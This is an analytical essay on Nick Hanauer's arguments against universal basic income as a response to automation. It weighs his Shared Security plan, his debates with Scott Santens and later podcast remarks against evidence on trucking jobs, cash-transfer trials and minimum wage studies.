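# Nick Hanauer's Case Against Universal Basic Income as the Answer to Automation

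## The 2015 Shared Security plan and the Brookings debate

Nick Hanauer is a Seattle venture capitalist who made his fortune by investing early in Amazon. He founded Civic Ventures, a public-policy incubator, hosts the podcast *Pitchfork Economics*, and campaigned for Seattle's $15 minimum wage. For more than a decade he has argued that rich people like him have too much power over what workers earn, and that this makes the whole economy poorer.

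Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, or every adult, with no income test or work requirement. The idea is older than the computer, but technology leaders who favor it usually do so because of automation. They argue that if software and robots come to do most of the work, most households will stop receiving wages and will need another source of income to buy what the machines make. Hanauer also worries about whether these customers will have money to spend, but he wants them to get it through better-paid work.

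His reason is a theory he calls middle-out economics. Hanauer's *Publications* lists articles on it and on the $15 wage from the summer of 2013. He argues that a secure middle class causes growth, whereas the familiar view is that growth comes first and a country can then afford a middle class. In his account, growth is a loop between innovation, which solves people's problems, and demand, which rewards the solutions people want. Both need large numbers of people who have money and feel safe enough to spend it, study or start a business, so higher wages are something like an investment in growth. The evidence he usually offers is the American boom from 1950 to 1980, when unions were strong and living standards rose quickly. That fits his theory, but it would also fit the theory that fast growth allowed employers to be generous.

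### An account for every worker

In the summer of 2015, Hanauer published *Shared Security, Shared Growth* with David Rolf, who led a union of home care workers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Shared Security* (2015) called the pair an "odd couple." *Shared Security, Shared Growth* applied the theory to job-based benefits. Americans had long received their sick pay, pensions and health insurance through an employer, but employers were turning employees into part-timers and contractors.

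Their Shared Security System combines an account that holds a worker's benefits with legal standards for the work itself. Whoever pays the worker also pays into her account each payday, much as employers pay Social Security tax. The contributions are prorated, so someone who works 30 hours a week at a hotel earns three-quarters of a full-time worker's benefits there, and someone who works 20 hours earns half. Workers can carry benefits between jobs, earning vacation days at one and taking them at the next. The contributions are also universal, so a company must make them even for a driver it calls a contractor.

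Proration is clever because it removes employers' reason to limit workers' hours. A hotel that holds its desk clerk to 29 hours a week avoids paying for full-time benefits, but if every hour carries its own share of benefits, the thirtieth hour costs no more than the twenty-ninth. The Roosevelt Institute thought Hanauer and Rolf had understated this benefit, and expected the plan to slow the shift to part-time and contract work as well as make such work bearable.

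Some of the money stays in the worker's name at a definite dollar value. It covers at least 15 days of vacation and five days of sick leave a year, a matching contribution to a retirement plan, and the health insurance contribution that the Affordable Care Act already required of employers. The worker and the employer also both pay small premiums into a common pool for unemployment insurance, workers' compensation, and paid family or medical leave. These benefits are pooled because nobody knows in advance who will draw on them, and no one can cash out a share. Hanauer and Rolf leave open who would hold the funds, suggesting the government, a nonprofit like the old Blue Cross, or the worker's own bank.

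The plan's more conventional labor standards include a federal minimum wage of $15, indexed to inflation and adjusted for local living costs. They would also raise the salary limit for overtime pay from $23,660 to $69,000. Employers would have to pay women and men equally, give fair notice of schedules, and let workers take the leave in their accounts without retaliation.

Hanauer and Rolf illustrate this with an invented worker called Zoe, a hotel front-desk clerk in her late twenties who lives outside Denver and never gets more than 29 hours a week. She supplements her wages with side work that provides no sick days. She gardens for about $100 a week, drives for Uber on weekend nights for about $150, and in tourist season rents out her apartment and sleeps at her parents' house.

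Hanauer and Rolf would charge companies like Uber $0.0769 per dollar of pay for paid leave, because 20 paid days off are 7.69% of the 260 working days in a full-time year. On the $250 a week Zoe earns from gardening and driving, that comes to about $19 a week, or $1,000 a year, in addition to the retirement match and the insurance. A person with no earnings would accrue nothing in the account. A UBI of $1,000 a month would pay Zoe $12,000 a year whether or not she worked.

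That comparison overstates basic income's advantage, because most of the money Zoe would get from the plan comes from the higher wage. Colorado's minimum wage was then $8.23 an hour. If the hotel pays her that and has to raise it to $15, she gains about $10,200 a year at 29 hours a week, provided the hotel doesn't cut her hours in response. The $12,000 also doesn't subtract the taxes she would pay to fund it. The whole plan is therefore worth nearly as much as a basic income to someone with a steady, badly paid job, but it offers little to someone without a job beyond unemployment insurance, if she worked before.

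Hanauer and Rolf do not discuss basic income in the essay. They call it "disingenuous" to blame globalization and new technologies for the decline of the middle class. They argue that politicians in Washington and the state capitals caused it by cutting taxes on billionaires, deregulating finance, and letting the minimum wage, the overtime threshold and labor's bargaining power erode. This argument is slightly at odds with their own description of apps that summon a contractor at the touch of a button. The two are consistent if, as they seem to mean, the app makes it cheap to hire people without benefits and the law determines whether a company may do so.

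The law professor Katherine Stone liked the plan but thought it unfinished. In *Beyond Shared Security*, she first asked who the employer is. Hanauer and Rolf had written "whatever entity is paying the worker," which left unclear whether a homeowner would owe a contribution every time a plumber fixes the faucet, or whether someone who buys a necklace at a craft fair employs the jeweler. About $400 of Zoe's $1,000 would have to come from the people whose hedges she trims, and Stone doubted that anyone would regard them as her employers. Even the $600 from Uber was in dispute, because California's labor commission had just ruled that a driver was Uber's employee, while Uber still insisted that it only ran a platform.

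Stone also found nothing in the plan to reverse the decline of unions, which by then covered less than 7% of the private-sector workforce. This is a strange omission, since a union president co-wrote the essay.

Her remaining objection, the most relevant to automation, is that contributions stop when the paycheck stops, and 20 days of leave is too short to retrain anyone. Stone preferred a European proposal called social drawing rights, under which people build up credits while they work and later spend them on months of training, family care or public service. This would help a mid-career worker whose trade disappears, but not someone who never gets a paid job because of automation, since both the credits and the accounts are earned only through work.

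### Holes, burgers and baristas

Hanauer debated Scott Santens, a basic income advocate and writer with the group Basic Income Action, at a Brookings Institution event on October 26, 2015. *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015) is the transcript. The moderator, Darrell West of Brookings, cited an Oxford University estimate that 47% of US workers had a high probability of seeing their jobs automated within 20 years, and asked whether technology was creating jobs or destroying them.

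Hanauer answered that it was "simply ridiculous" to call technology a net destroyer of jobs. He gave the example of digging holes. People once dug with their fingernails, until someone with a stick put them out of business, and then someone else brought a shovel. Today, he said, one person with a machine digs as many holes as thousands of people could by hand, yet more people than ever dig holes for a living, and they live incomparably better. He added that nobody 40 years earlier would have predicted the country's roughly 50,000 yoga studios.

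This is hard to fault as history, but as a forecast it depends on the next machines resembling earlier ones, each of which took over a limited set of tasks and left people others to move to. An audience member raised this problem, suggesting that once a capable robot exists, teaching it another job may take no more than an app, so mail carriers and home care aides could lose their work at about the same time. A long-run average also leaves out the digger who never found other work. Hanauer accepted this last point, saying that disruption grows with the quality of the invention and that "civic innovation" has to keep pace with commercial innovation.

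He next argued that robots cannot take people's jobs because they "do not eat." If machines flipped all the burgers and nobody earned a wage, he reasoned, there would be nobody to buy the burgers.

The question is a good one, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. A burger chain that replaces its cooks saves all of their wages and loses only the small part they spent on its burgers. Each chain therefore has a reason to automate, even if they all suffer once every chain has done it. The argument shows that somebody has to provide customers with money, but wages are only one way to do that. Earlier that year, Santens had started from the same worry in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck* and ended up with basic income, writing that consumers "must be freely given their purchasing power." Both men think an economy can't function without paying customers, but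 Hanauer trusts people to arrange for enough well-paid work and Santens does not.

Hanauer rejected the idea that low skill explains low pay. He said a Starbucks barista is as well trained as an autoworker of the 1950s or 1960s who earned a good middle-class income, and Starbucks is as profitable as General Motors was in its day. "The difference is power," he said. Hanauer compared the companies, but an economist would want to know how much each worker adds per hour. The claim matters for policy because baristas need training if they earn little for lack of skills, but if they earn little because they cannot bargain, training won't help much and a higher minimum wage will.

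Santens thought the trend in jobs was worse than Hanauer allowed. For decades, he said, the economy had been losing middle-skill jobs and moving people into low-skill ones in fast food, at checkouts and in other services. There were many of these for every well-paid programming job, and they were the jobs machines could most easily take next. New jobs had always appeared, but he saw no comfort in that if the new ones were worse and wouldn't last. Hanauer disputed this by comparing today's jobs with those of 100 years ago, which were plainly less skilled on the whole. That doesn't answer Santens's point about recent decades, because work can become more skilled over a century even if middle-skill jobs disappear in the last third of it.

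### The truck drivers, eleven years on

Santens's main example was trucking. He told the audience that truck driver was the most common job in the country and that self-driving trucks were already being tested. He said their arrival would "happen fast" and put 10 million drivers and people in related jobs out of work within a very short time. He asked where another 10 million jobs would come from.

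In his article, Santens had reached numbers of that size by starting with 3.5 million professional drivers, adding 5.2 million other people in the trucking industry, and then counting the motels and restaurants that depend on them. He expected massive disruption to begin between 2020 and 2030, perhaps as early as 2025, and thought the only real barrier to adoption was legal.

Hanauer's reply on the day was weak. He pointed to YouTube, where in ten years "thousands and tens of thousands" of former truck drivers might make a creative living, but that is far fewer than 10 million. He did better at the end of the session, when he guaranteed that transport automation would look nothing like what anyone in the room was predicting.

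Truck-driving jobs have not disappeared so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*, reported 1,678,280 heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers. Ten years later, the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reported 2,062,040, an increase of 23%. A change of definition may explain a little of the increase, since *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021*, explicitly includes tow truck drivers and the 2015 edition does not mention them.

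Santens's total of 3.5 million drivers matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics count for every kind of truck and delivery driver in 2025, which was 3,454,520. The total is so large because it includes about 1.4 million people who drive light vans or sell goods along a route, and a truck that can steer itself down a highway does not replace them. The largest American occupation is now home health and personal care aides, at 4.3 million, not truck drivers.

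Government forecasters do not expect a sharp drop in truck-driving jobs either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects that these jobs will grow 4% between 2024 and 2034. Trucking companies employed about 1.47 million people across all occupations in October 2026, according to the preliminary count in the bureau's *Truck Transportation*, almost exactly as many as in July.

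Self-driving trucks exist, and 2026 has been their best year. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes the early 2020s as "a graveyard of failed startups" but now sees signs of progress. The developer Aurora had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 and had an agreement with a large freight carrier for 500 trucks. Its manufacturing partner aims to be building 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). In August, Aurora and its rival Kodiak received California's first permits to test self-driving trucks, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The Teamsters, the drivers' union, had sued days earlier to overturn the rules that allowed them.

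The number of driverless trucks is still tiny. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that Aurora plans to have 200 at work by the end of 2026, though that figure may not be right. A person may drive for only 11 hours before a long rest. If each driverless truck therefore does the work of three people, 200 trucks would replace 600 drivers, and a factory making 1,000 trucks a year would replace another 3,000 drivers annually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 237,600 openings for heavy-truck drivers each year, many of them from people retiring or changing jobs, so normal turnover would hide the whole effect at that pace.

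The pace could still pick up before Santens's forecast period ends in 2030. Even then, job losses may fall well short of his figure. A researcher in Penn Today's *Science fiction or the future of trucking?* guessed that a couple of hundred thousand jobs would be lost. The researcher pointed out that most drivers also load, unload and do paperwork, and that self-driving highway trucks would need many local drivers to meet them at the edge of town.

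Santens was wrong about the speed and almost certainly about the scale. This doesn't prove Hanauer's claim that displaced people find other work, often better work, because trucking has not yet displaced enough people to test it.

### "Incredibly intrigued"

Hanauer argued surprisingly little against basic income that day, given his later views. He called it a legitimate potential innovation, presented it alongside his own Shared Security System, and said he wasn't sure what the right answer was. When Santens argued that a guaranteed income would let people refuse bad jobs, Hanauer agreed that it could shift power from owners to workers in a constructive way and said he was "incredibly intrigued" by the idea.

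He even had a middle-out case for paying people who don't work. He told the audience that Social Security keeps old people from becoming homeless and also keeps them spending, which contributes to growth. By that reasoning, a UBI would do the same for everyone else.

The two men did differ about work. Santens wanted society to aim for "full unemployment," with machines doing the drudgery and people free to choose what to do with their time. Hanauer said that he could live a life of pure leisure but worked like a maniac, as did his rich friends. He also quoted a Seattle cook who had told a reporter that $15 an hour made cooking legitimate as a craft. Hanauer thought there was something "magical" and validating in being paid properly for what you do. A monthly check that goes to everybody can't supply that validation, although he did not draw this conclusion at the time.

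He wanted a trial of basic income and said, "It would be fantastic if a state could give it a throw." Congress would never pass one, he said, but a city or state might, just as Seattle had gone first on the $15 minimum wage and encouraged other places to follow.

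## The 2019 podcast: Hanauer's objections and the advocates' replies

In 2019, Andrew Yang was running for the Democratic presidential nomination on a proposal to pay every adult a UBI of $1,000 a month. His main argument was that self-driving trucks would put drivers out of work. Hanauer discussed both subjects on his podcast that year, first automation and then, in August, basic income. His co-host was Paul Constant, a writer at Civic Ventures.

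### From a good job to a bad one

Of the guests on the automation episode of *Pitchfork Economics*, Heidi Shierholz gave Hanauer's case the most support. She was the policy director of the Economic Policy Institute and a former chief economist at the US Department of Labor, and she said that no new technology had ever caused a lasting fall in the total number of jobs. More than 80% of American workers were in farming in the early 1800s and fewer than 2% are now, but the money people saved on food created jobs elsewhere. Her argument is a larger-scale version of Hanauer's argument about digging holes, and it is weak as a forecast for the same reason.

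Her comments about the people who do lose their jobs were more useful. She wanted training and a stronger safety net for them, but above all better jobs. Losing a decent union job is much worse if the remaining jobs are bad. One of the hosts gave the example of a worker who had earned $30 an hour with health insurance and could now find only $7.25 without it.

Labor standards therefore matter even if automation destroys the job. With a $15 minimum wage, the same worker would lose half of her hourly pay instead of three-quarters. But the higher minimum, like the 2015 benefit accounts, would not help her until she found another job.

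Hanauer again blamed workers' loss of power, but the other guest, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, thought the decline of unions explained only a small part of the problem. In his view, companies had also put too much effort into technology that replaces workers and too little into technology that gives them new things to do. But he shared Hanauer's dislike of a possible future in which a few very creative people get rich and a basic income keeps everyone else content.

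### "Not a big fan"

Hanauer opened the August episode of *Pitchfork Economics* by listing what supporters like about UBI: it would pay people for raising children, make starting a business less risky, increase consumer spending, and share the gains from productivity. He then said he was "not a big fan," because higher labor standards alone could solve 90% of the economy's challenges. Many people need a UBI, he argued, only because their employers pay them so poorly, and those employers would love everyone to believe nothing can be done about it.

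The online transcript attributes this speech to Constant, but it is almost certainly Hanauer's. The opening clip credits Hanauer with a line from it, and he made the same argument again in 2026. The transcript seems to swap the two men's names throughout the introduction and the interviews. The interviewer labeled Hanauer says he is a writer, and a guest speaking to him refers to "Nick" as someone else.

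### Who gets the subsidy?

Constant next objected that UBI "could wind up being a subsidy for bad employment," and Hanauer agreed. If the government covers part of a worker's rent, a company can pay her less and she will still get by.

Scott Santens, who had debated Hanauer in 2015, was a guest on the episode. He repeated his argument from that debate that a basic income lets people refuse bad jobs, which he called the "power to say no." He said it also gives people the "freedom to say yes" to unpaid work, such as volunteering or caring for a relative, which a minimum wage does not support.

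Whether cash subsidizes employers depends largely on whether people have to work to get it. Suppose a cleaner won't take a job for less than $12 an hour because she has to pay for bus fare and a babysitter. If the government adds $3 for every hour she works, she will accept $9 from the employer. Other people like her will too, so the employer can cut the wage it offers. If the government instead sends her $1,000 a month whether she works or not, she keeps that money even if she turns down the job. The employer still has to offer $12, and perhaps more, since she is now less desperate.

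Kasy (2018) makes this argument against the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) in *Why a Universal Basic Income Is Better Than Subsidies of Low-Wage Work*. The credit tops up the pay of low earners, mostly parents, and gives nothing to people without earnings. When Congress expanded it in the 1990s, more people looked for low-wage work, which seems to have pushed wages down, so part of the money went to employers.

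Rothstein (2009), in *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, simulated the size of the effect. Each dollar spent on the EITC raised after-tax incomes by $0.73. A dollar spent on a negative income tax, which pays the most to people with no earnings and less as they earn more, raised them by $1.39. The extra 39 cents comes from employers, who have to pay more because fewer people want the work. A UBI funded by an income tax works in much the same way as a negative income tax.

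So the objection fits the EITC better than it fits UBI. But in Rothstein's simulation wages rise because people work less, so an advocate who relies on that result can't also promise that nobody will work less. The threat of quitting might be enough to raise pay, but only if employers believe it.

Santens also gave an example that partly supports the objection. He said that with a basic income, the country might not need a minimum wage at all. Unpleasant jobs would have to pay more, but somebody might gladly do an enjoyable job for $7 an hour on top of the basic income, and at $15 an hour that job might not exist. In that case the UBI does allow the employer to pay less. Santens doesn't mind, because the worker has chosen the job freely, but it is an odd argument to make to Hanauer, who campaigned for a $15 minimum wage.

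The obvious answer is to have both a UBI and a minimum wage, which Santens was also open to. Equitable Growth's *The Earned Income Tax Credit* points out that a minimum wage limits how much of the credit employers can capture, and calls the two policies complements. A minimum wage ought to complement a UBI too, since it would stop pay from falling in pleasant jobs without stopping it from rising in the others.

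Dorian Warren, a co-founder of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, responded to the subsidy objection in the Aspen Institute's *The Promise of Guaranteed Income* (2023). He said that cash lets people turn down a bad job or ask for a raise without fear, and called it a "universal strike fund." Other speakers pointed to the pandemic, when the government sent out stimulus checks, record numbers of people quit, and low-wage employers complained that they had to offer more. This suggests that cash can raise pay, but employers were also reopening and hiring. For much of the period, unemployed people were getting an extra $300 or $600 a week that they would lose by taking a job, so the pandemic was a poor test of unconditional cash.

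In the best American trial, a guaranteed income did not improve the quality of people's jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois got $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The researchers could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour from the larger payment.

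This is a problem for Santens's argument, because it suggests that people given $1,000 a month either don't hold out for better offers or don't get them. It is weaker evidence about a national UBI, because a thousand people scattered over 19 counties can't make employers raise their offers, but an entire workforce with the same money might.

### Three trillion dollars

Hanauer's third objection was the cost. He assumed that a payment large enough to matter would be around $1,000 a month, multiplied it by 140 or 150 million workers, and got about $1.8 trillion a year. He said taxing the rich wouldn't be enough, because the top 1% together earned only about $2 trillion a year.

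His multiplication was right for 150 million people, but he left out pensioners, students, the unemployed and parents at home, who would also receive a UBI. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so giving each of them $12,000 would cost over $3 trillion. The federal government's total revenue in 2019 was about $3.5 trillion.

That is the gross cost, and Santens has argued for years that the net cost is what matters. If a woman receives $12,000 in basic income and pays $12,000 more in tax to fund it, the budget shows $12,000 of new spending, but she has as much money as before and nobody else has paid anything for her.

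With a $12,000 basic income and an extra 20% tax on everybody's income, someone who earns $60,000 would break even. Someone who earns $30,000 would pay $6,000 in extra tax and come out $6,000 ahead, while a lawyer who earns $200,000 would pay $40,000 and end up $28,000 behind. The policy's net cost is the total amount transferred from people like the lawyer to people like the lower earner, which is far smaller than the sum of all the checks. That amount depends on which tax Congress chooses.

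The gross figure still matters. The woman on $60,000 is no poorer, but she keeps 20 cents less of every extra dollar she earns, which may make overtime less attractive. Congress would also have to pass a $3 trillion tax increase, and many voters would notice the tax before the check.

Santens has since proposed several ways to pay for a basic income. One is a 10% value-added tax, a sales tax collected at each stage of production, which he estimates would raise $1.76 trillion a year. That is almost exactly the sum Hanauer didn't know where to find, but divided among all Americans it comes to only a little over $450 a month each. Hanauer gave up on finding the money too quickly, but he was right that $1,000 a month is very hard to fund.

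### Constant's worry about the safety net

A government could also pay for a UBI by abolishing other benefits, which bothered Constant most. He told Santens that some people will always face disasters that a fixed monthly sum can't cover. He said it would take many months of basic income to pay off one ambulance ride.

Santens replied that only a small minority of supporters want UBI to replace everything else. He saw it as a floor to build on, and wanted universal health care as well. He added that the existing safety net fails many people, because 13 million Americans in poverty get nothing from federal programs.

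The minority had some influence, though. Sukhi Samra, who ran a guaranteed income trial in Stockton, California, told Constant that Yang's plan was meant to replace existing benefits, while hers would only add to them. Santens had just called Yang's plan the most progressive policy of any Democratic candidate. In 2023, Warren took a position closer to Constant's, saying that replacing the safety net would undermine the power workers have now.

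Constant's example was Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly share of its oil money since 1982. The check was $1,600 in 2018. Governor Mike Dunleavy had promised to raise it to $3,000, and Constant said Dunleavy had cut $400 million from the state budget to do so, reducing funding for the public universities, Medicaid, benefits for the elderly and services for the homeless.

Constant talked as if Alaskans were getting the bigger check, but the 2019 dividend was $1,606, according to Vivalt and colleagues. Alaska's experience therefore can't show whether people are better off with cash than with services, but it does show how a payment to every voter can threaten services that only some of them use. A UBI with its own dedicated tax would compete less directly with those services, although a later Congress could change the arrangement.

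### "Stuff to do"

Hanauer's remaining objection was that people "need stuff to do." From what he had observed, very few function well without a compelling reason to do it. He accepted that a small share would thrive on the freedom, but said he hadn't met many of them.

Santens thought this confused work with paid jobs. He lived on monthly contributions from supporters through Patreon, and said this income let him write and give his articles away. He is an unconvincing example because he is a writer with a cause, the sort of person Hanauer had made an exception for.

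Trials can at least show whether ordinary people stop working. Samra's trial began in February 2019 and gave 125 Stockton residents $500 a month for 18 months, with no conditions and no public money. She avoided the word "basic" because $500 wouldn't cover anyone's basic needs. She had no results yet, only stories like one about a father who could now pay for his children's tutoring and softball.

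Advocates later cited the results often. Natalie Foster, whose Economic Security Project had helped to fund the trial, told the Aspen Institute audience that recipients "found full-time work at double the rate of the control group." The evaluators reported that the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40% over the first year, while the control group's share rose from 32% to 37%. The recipients' increase was more than twice as large, but the difference was seven percentage points, or about nine of the 125 recipients.

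The OpenResearch trial was eight times larger and had the opposite result. Vivalt and colleagues found that the $1,000 payments reduced labor market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Other adults in the household reduced their work by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less, so its total income rose by about 71 cents.

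A German trial found no reduction in working hours. About 120 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years, and the German Institute for Economic Research reported in 2025 that they kept working around 40 hours a week, much like the comparison group. The trial was about the size of Stockton's, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one.

Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 122 American trials that began between 2017 and 2025. Only 30 of them had assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points, but the effects in individual trials ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. In the four largest trials, which included OpenResearch's, the payments lowered the share by an average of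 3.2 points.

The large trials deserve more weight, because chance can produce big swings among 100 or 150 people. Keeping track of participants matters too. The largest trial, in Los Angeles, lost track of 55% of its participants, while OpenResearch still got answers from 96% near the end. The best estimate for payments of this kind is therefore a modest reduction in work, far short of a general retreat from it.

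This evidence doesn't quite settle Hanauer's point about how people function when nothing requires them to do anything, because few could give up work altogether on $1,000 a month and the trials contain hardly anyone who did. The OpenResearch recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers found no increase in the hours they gave to child care or self-improvement. But Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents in the same trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. A little more free time doesn't seem to have harmed recipients, who said they felt better in the first year and about the same as the control group after that.

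### What a trial leaves out

A permanent UBI could affect work quite differently from a temporary one. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has a good reason to keep her job, which she might not have if the money were hers for life. A temporary program could also exaggerate the drop in work, if people take time off while the payments last. American lottery winners, whose gains are often large and lasting, cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, according to research that Corinth and Mayhew cite.

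Nobody in the trials paid a new tax to fund them, since the money came from donors or governments, so the trials also can't show how the woman on $60,000 or the lawyer would respond. Most recipients were poor, and nearly all the American trials with job results took place during or soon after the pandemic. No trial has been large enough to change what local employers pay, which is the effect Santens was counting on.

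Alaska's dividend is permanent and universal, but it is less than a seventh of $12,000 a year. One study found that it had no effect on work, and another found a modest reduction. The Marshall Islands has adopted what Santens calls the first national UBI, though its effects in a small Pacific country may not be a good guide to its effects in the United States.

Hanauer had almost none of this evidence in August 2019, when the Stockton payments had been running for about six months. He ended the episode "somewhat skeptical" but still thought UBI was an important idea. He said "we should experiment" because trying UBI in a few places would almost certainly teach people more about whether it makes sense.

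## The 2026 podcast on AI job loss: higher wages and guaranteed jobs

By 2026 the worry about automation had moved from truck drivers to office workers, and Hanauer had lost patience with basic income. He said so on a *Pitchfork Economics* episode about AI and job loss, with co-host Paul Constant and guest Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labor economist. The episode probably came out on June 16. Civic Ventures' *Pitchfork Economics with Nick Hanauer* lists it right after the June 9 episode, and the show usually comes out on Tuesdays.

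Constant began by asking whether Hanauer knew anyone who had lost a job to AI. Hanauer didn't think he did. Constant knew at least a dozen people, starting with freelancers who wrote blurbs for travel publications. Hanauer said companies can compete by being cheaper or better, and he suspected many would keep their staff and use AI to do better work. Constant replied that a lot of companies choose to be cheaper.

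### "A problem that need not exist"

Hanauer brought up UBI himself and said again that he was not a big fan. He argued that a law requiring large companies to pay workers enough to live without food stamps would by itself remove 90% of the challenge in the economy and probably double the growth rate. UBI was therefore "solving a problem that need not exist." He also accused the technology leaders who favor it of self-dealing, because "they're not going to have to pay for it." After Edwards had left, he said "UBI is dumb" and called a federal job guarantee "a fantastic idea" with much better economics, but didn't explain what made the economics better.

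The contempt was new, but Hanauer had already called a job guarantee the more plausible idea in 2019, on the *Pitchfork Economics* episode that followed the one on UBI.

Hanauer was also more flexible about UBI in a debate on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* earlier that June, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said only that he wasn't a fan of it "at the moment." He liked Senator Bernie Sanders's idea that the public should own half the stock of AI companies, and compared it to Norway's oil fund. The worst result of this he could imagine was that a few dozen men would be worth $100 billion instead of $200 billion. When the host asked whether this was a kind of UBI, Hanauer answered that it was a sovereign wealth fund. But that describes where the money comes from, not how it reaches people. If the fund sent every citizen the same dividend, it would be paying a basic income, though perhaps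 a small one.

### Edwards's case

Edwards raises a different objection, that cash doesn't repair a broken market. Someone with an extra $20,000 a year may still be unable to afford both health insurance and child care. "You can out earn a market failure, but you can't change it," she said. In *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, she called the AI companies' version of UBI "profoundly inadequate" and proposed free child care and automatic enrollment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She is more sympathetic to the civil rights leaders who wanted a guaranteed income so that workers could stand up to employers.

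This is a good argument against a UBI that replaces public services, but it is much weaker against Santens's version, which comes with universal health care.

Edwards said she would start with labor standards that the government could change quickly, such as a higher minimum wage and paid sick days, and then reform taxes to pay for larger programs. She also wants to rebuild unemployment insurance. The states run the present system, so benefits depend on where a worker lives. A former employer gets 21 days to confirm that the worker wasn't fired for misconduct, and many wait until the last day, by which time the worker may have gone a month without income. Edwards wants a federal program that pays a generous benefit for about six weeks, even to people who quit. Those who need longer would reapply and get counseling.

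Someone still out of work after nine months to a year would move to a separate program. It could pay for a move across the country, help her start a business, or support her through two years of training as a nurse or teacher. The government might also buy her house at cost so that she could leave a depressed town. Edwards complained that government retraining now tends to be something like eight weeks of learning to drive a forklift, because longer courses cost too much.

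She is confident in such programs because of the pandemic. The economy lost 22.5 million jobs in five weeks, more than any estimate of AI job losses she had seen, and the labor market recovered within three years. Hanauer took this as proof that the country has the answers if it wants them. But many of those workers returned to jobs that still needed doing once the virus was under control, and jobs lost to AI may not come back. The successful response also included sending cash to families, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that cash is dumb.

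### Testing the 90%

Nobody can measure 90% of an economy's challenges, but federal data cover some of the people Hanauer has in mind. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that about 9 million working adults lived in households on food stamps, and that around 70% of them worked at least 35 hours a week. This supports his basic complaint, because a shortage of work is not the main problem for most of these people.

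But about 40 million people received food stamps in all. A raise would also help those workers' children, who were many of the other recipients, but it would not help recipients who were retired, disabled or unemployed.

The size of the raise also matters. Under the usual federal limit in June 2026, a household stopped qualifying for food stamps once its income passed 130% of the poverty line. A single person working full time would reach that limit at about $9.80 an hour. A single parent with two children would need about $16.70, or about $23 if her employer gave her only 29 hours a week, like Zoe in Hanauer and Rolf's essay. No employer can set wages by the size of each worker's family, so some parents would stay on food stamps at almost any minimum wage Congress might pass.

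The growth claim is much harder to believe. The US economy has grown by a little over 2% a year this century. Doubling that would exceed even the boom of 1950 to 1980, when growth averaged about 3.6%. If all 9 million of those workers got a raise of $10,000 a year and spent every cent, and no customer or shareholder cut back to pay for it, spending would rise by $90 billion, or 0.3% of an economy of about $30 trillion. That increase would happen once, while doubling the growth rate requires about 2 percentage points more growth every year. Better-paid workers may also quit less often or start more businesses, as middle-out economics predicts, but those effects would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

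### Do higher wages bring the machines sooner?

A higher wage makes machines cheaper relative to workers. Critics of the $15 minimum wage made this argument in 2019, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to apply it nationwide. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would raise pay for at least 17 million people and eliminate 1.3 million jobs, although it said the loss could be anywhere from about zero to 3.7 million.

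Economists had evidence for both sides. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found that when the minimum wage rises, low-skilled workers hold fewer of the jobs that machines can do, and some end up with no job. Doruk Cengiz and three colleagues studied 138 state minimum wage increases and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. These findings can both be right if employers automate some tasks and hire people for others, though the new jobs don't necessarily go to the workers who lost theirs.

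California has since provided a tougher test by raising the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour in April 2024. Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues estimated that the increase eliminated about 18,000 jobs, or roughly 3% of the state's fast-food workforce, while Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy found no job losses.

Moderate increases therefore seem to do little harm to total employment, and even a steep one seems to have done limited harm. But the employers in these studies could buy only the machines available at the time. If software becomes able to take orders and answer phones for a few cents an hour, employers may replace more workers after the next increase, or they may automate regardless of the minimum wage.

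### How a job guarantee works

A job guarantee would help people whom a minimum wage can't, because the government would hire anyone private employers didn't. Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at Bard College, described it on the 2019 episode of *Pitchfork Economics* as employment insurance. In her account, anyone who can't find work can take a public-service job at a living wage and is paid only for the days they turn up. People who refuse the job keep their right to unemployment benefits.

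Tcherneva thought infrastructure alone couldn't supply these jobs, because nobody can start building enough bridges the month a recession begins. She wanted the program to include after-school activities, care for elderly people, checks for lead pipes and environmental work. She also wanted it to be permanent, growing in a recession and shrinking as private employers started hiring again, so the economy could adjust without throwing people out of work. She argued that even a short spell of unemployment raises people's risk of death and harms their children.

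The guarantee would also set a minimum standard for pay and treatment in private jobs. A warehouse that paid less than the public program or treated workers worse would lose its staff. This is close to Santens's "power to say no," except that workers would have to take another job to use that power.

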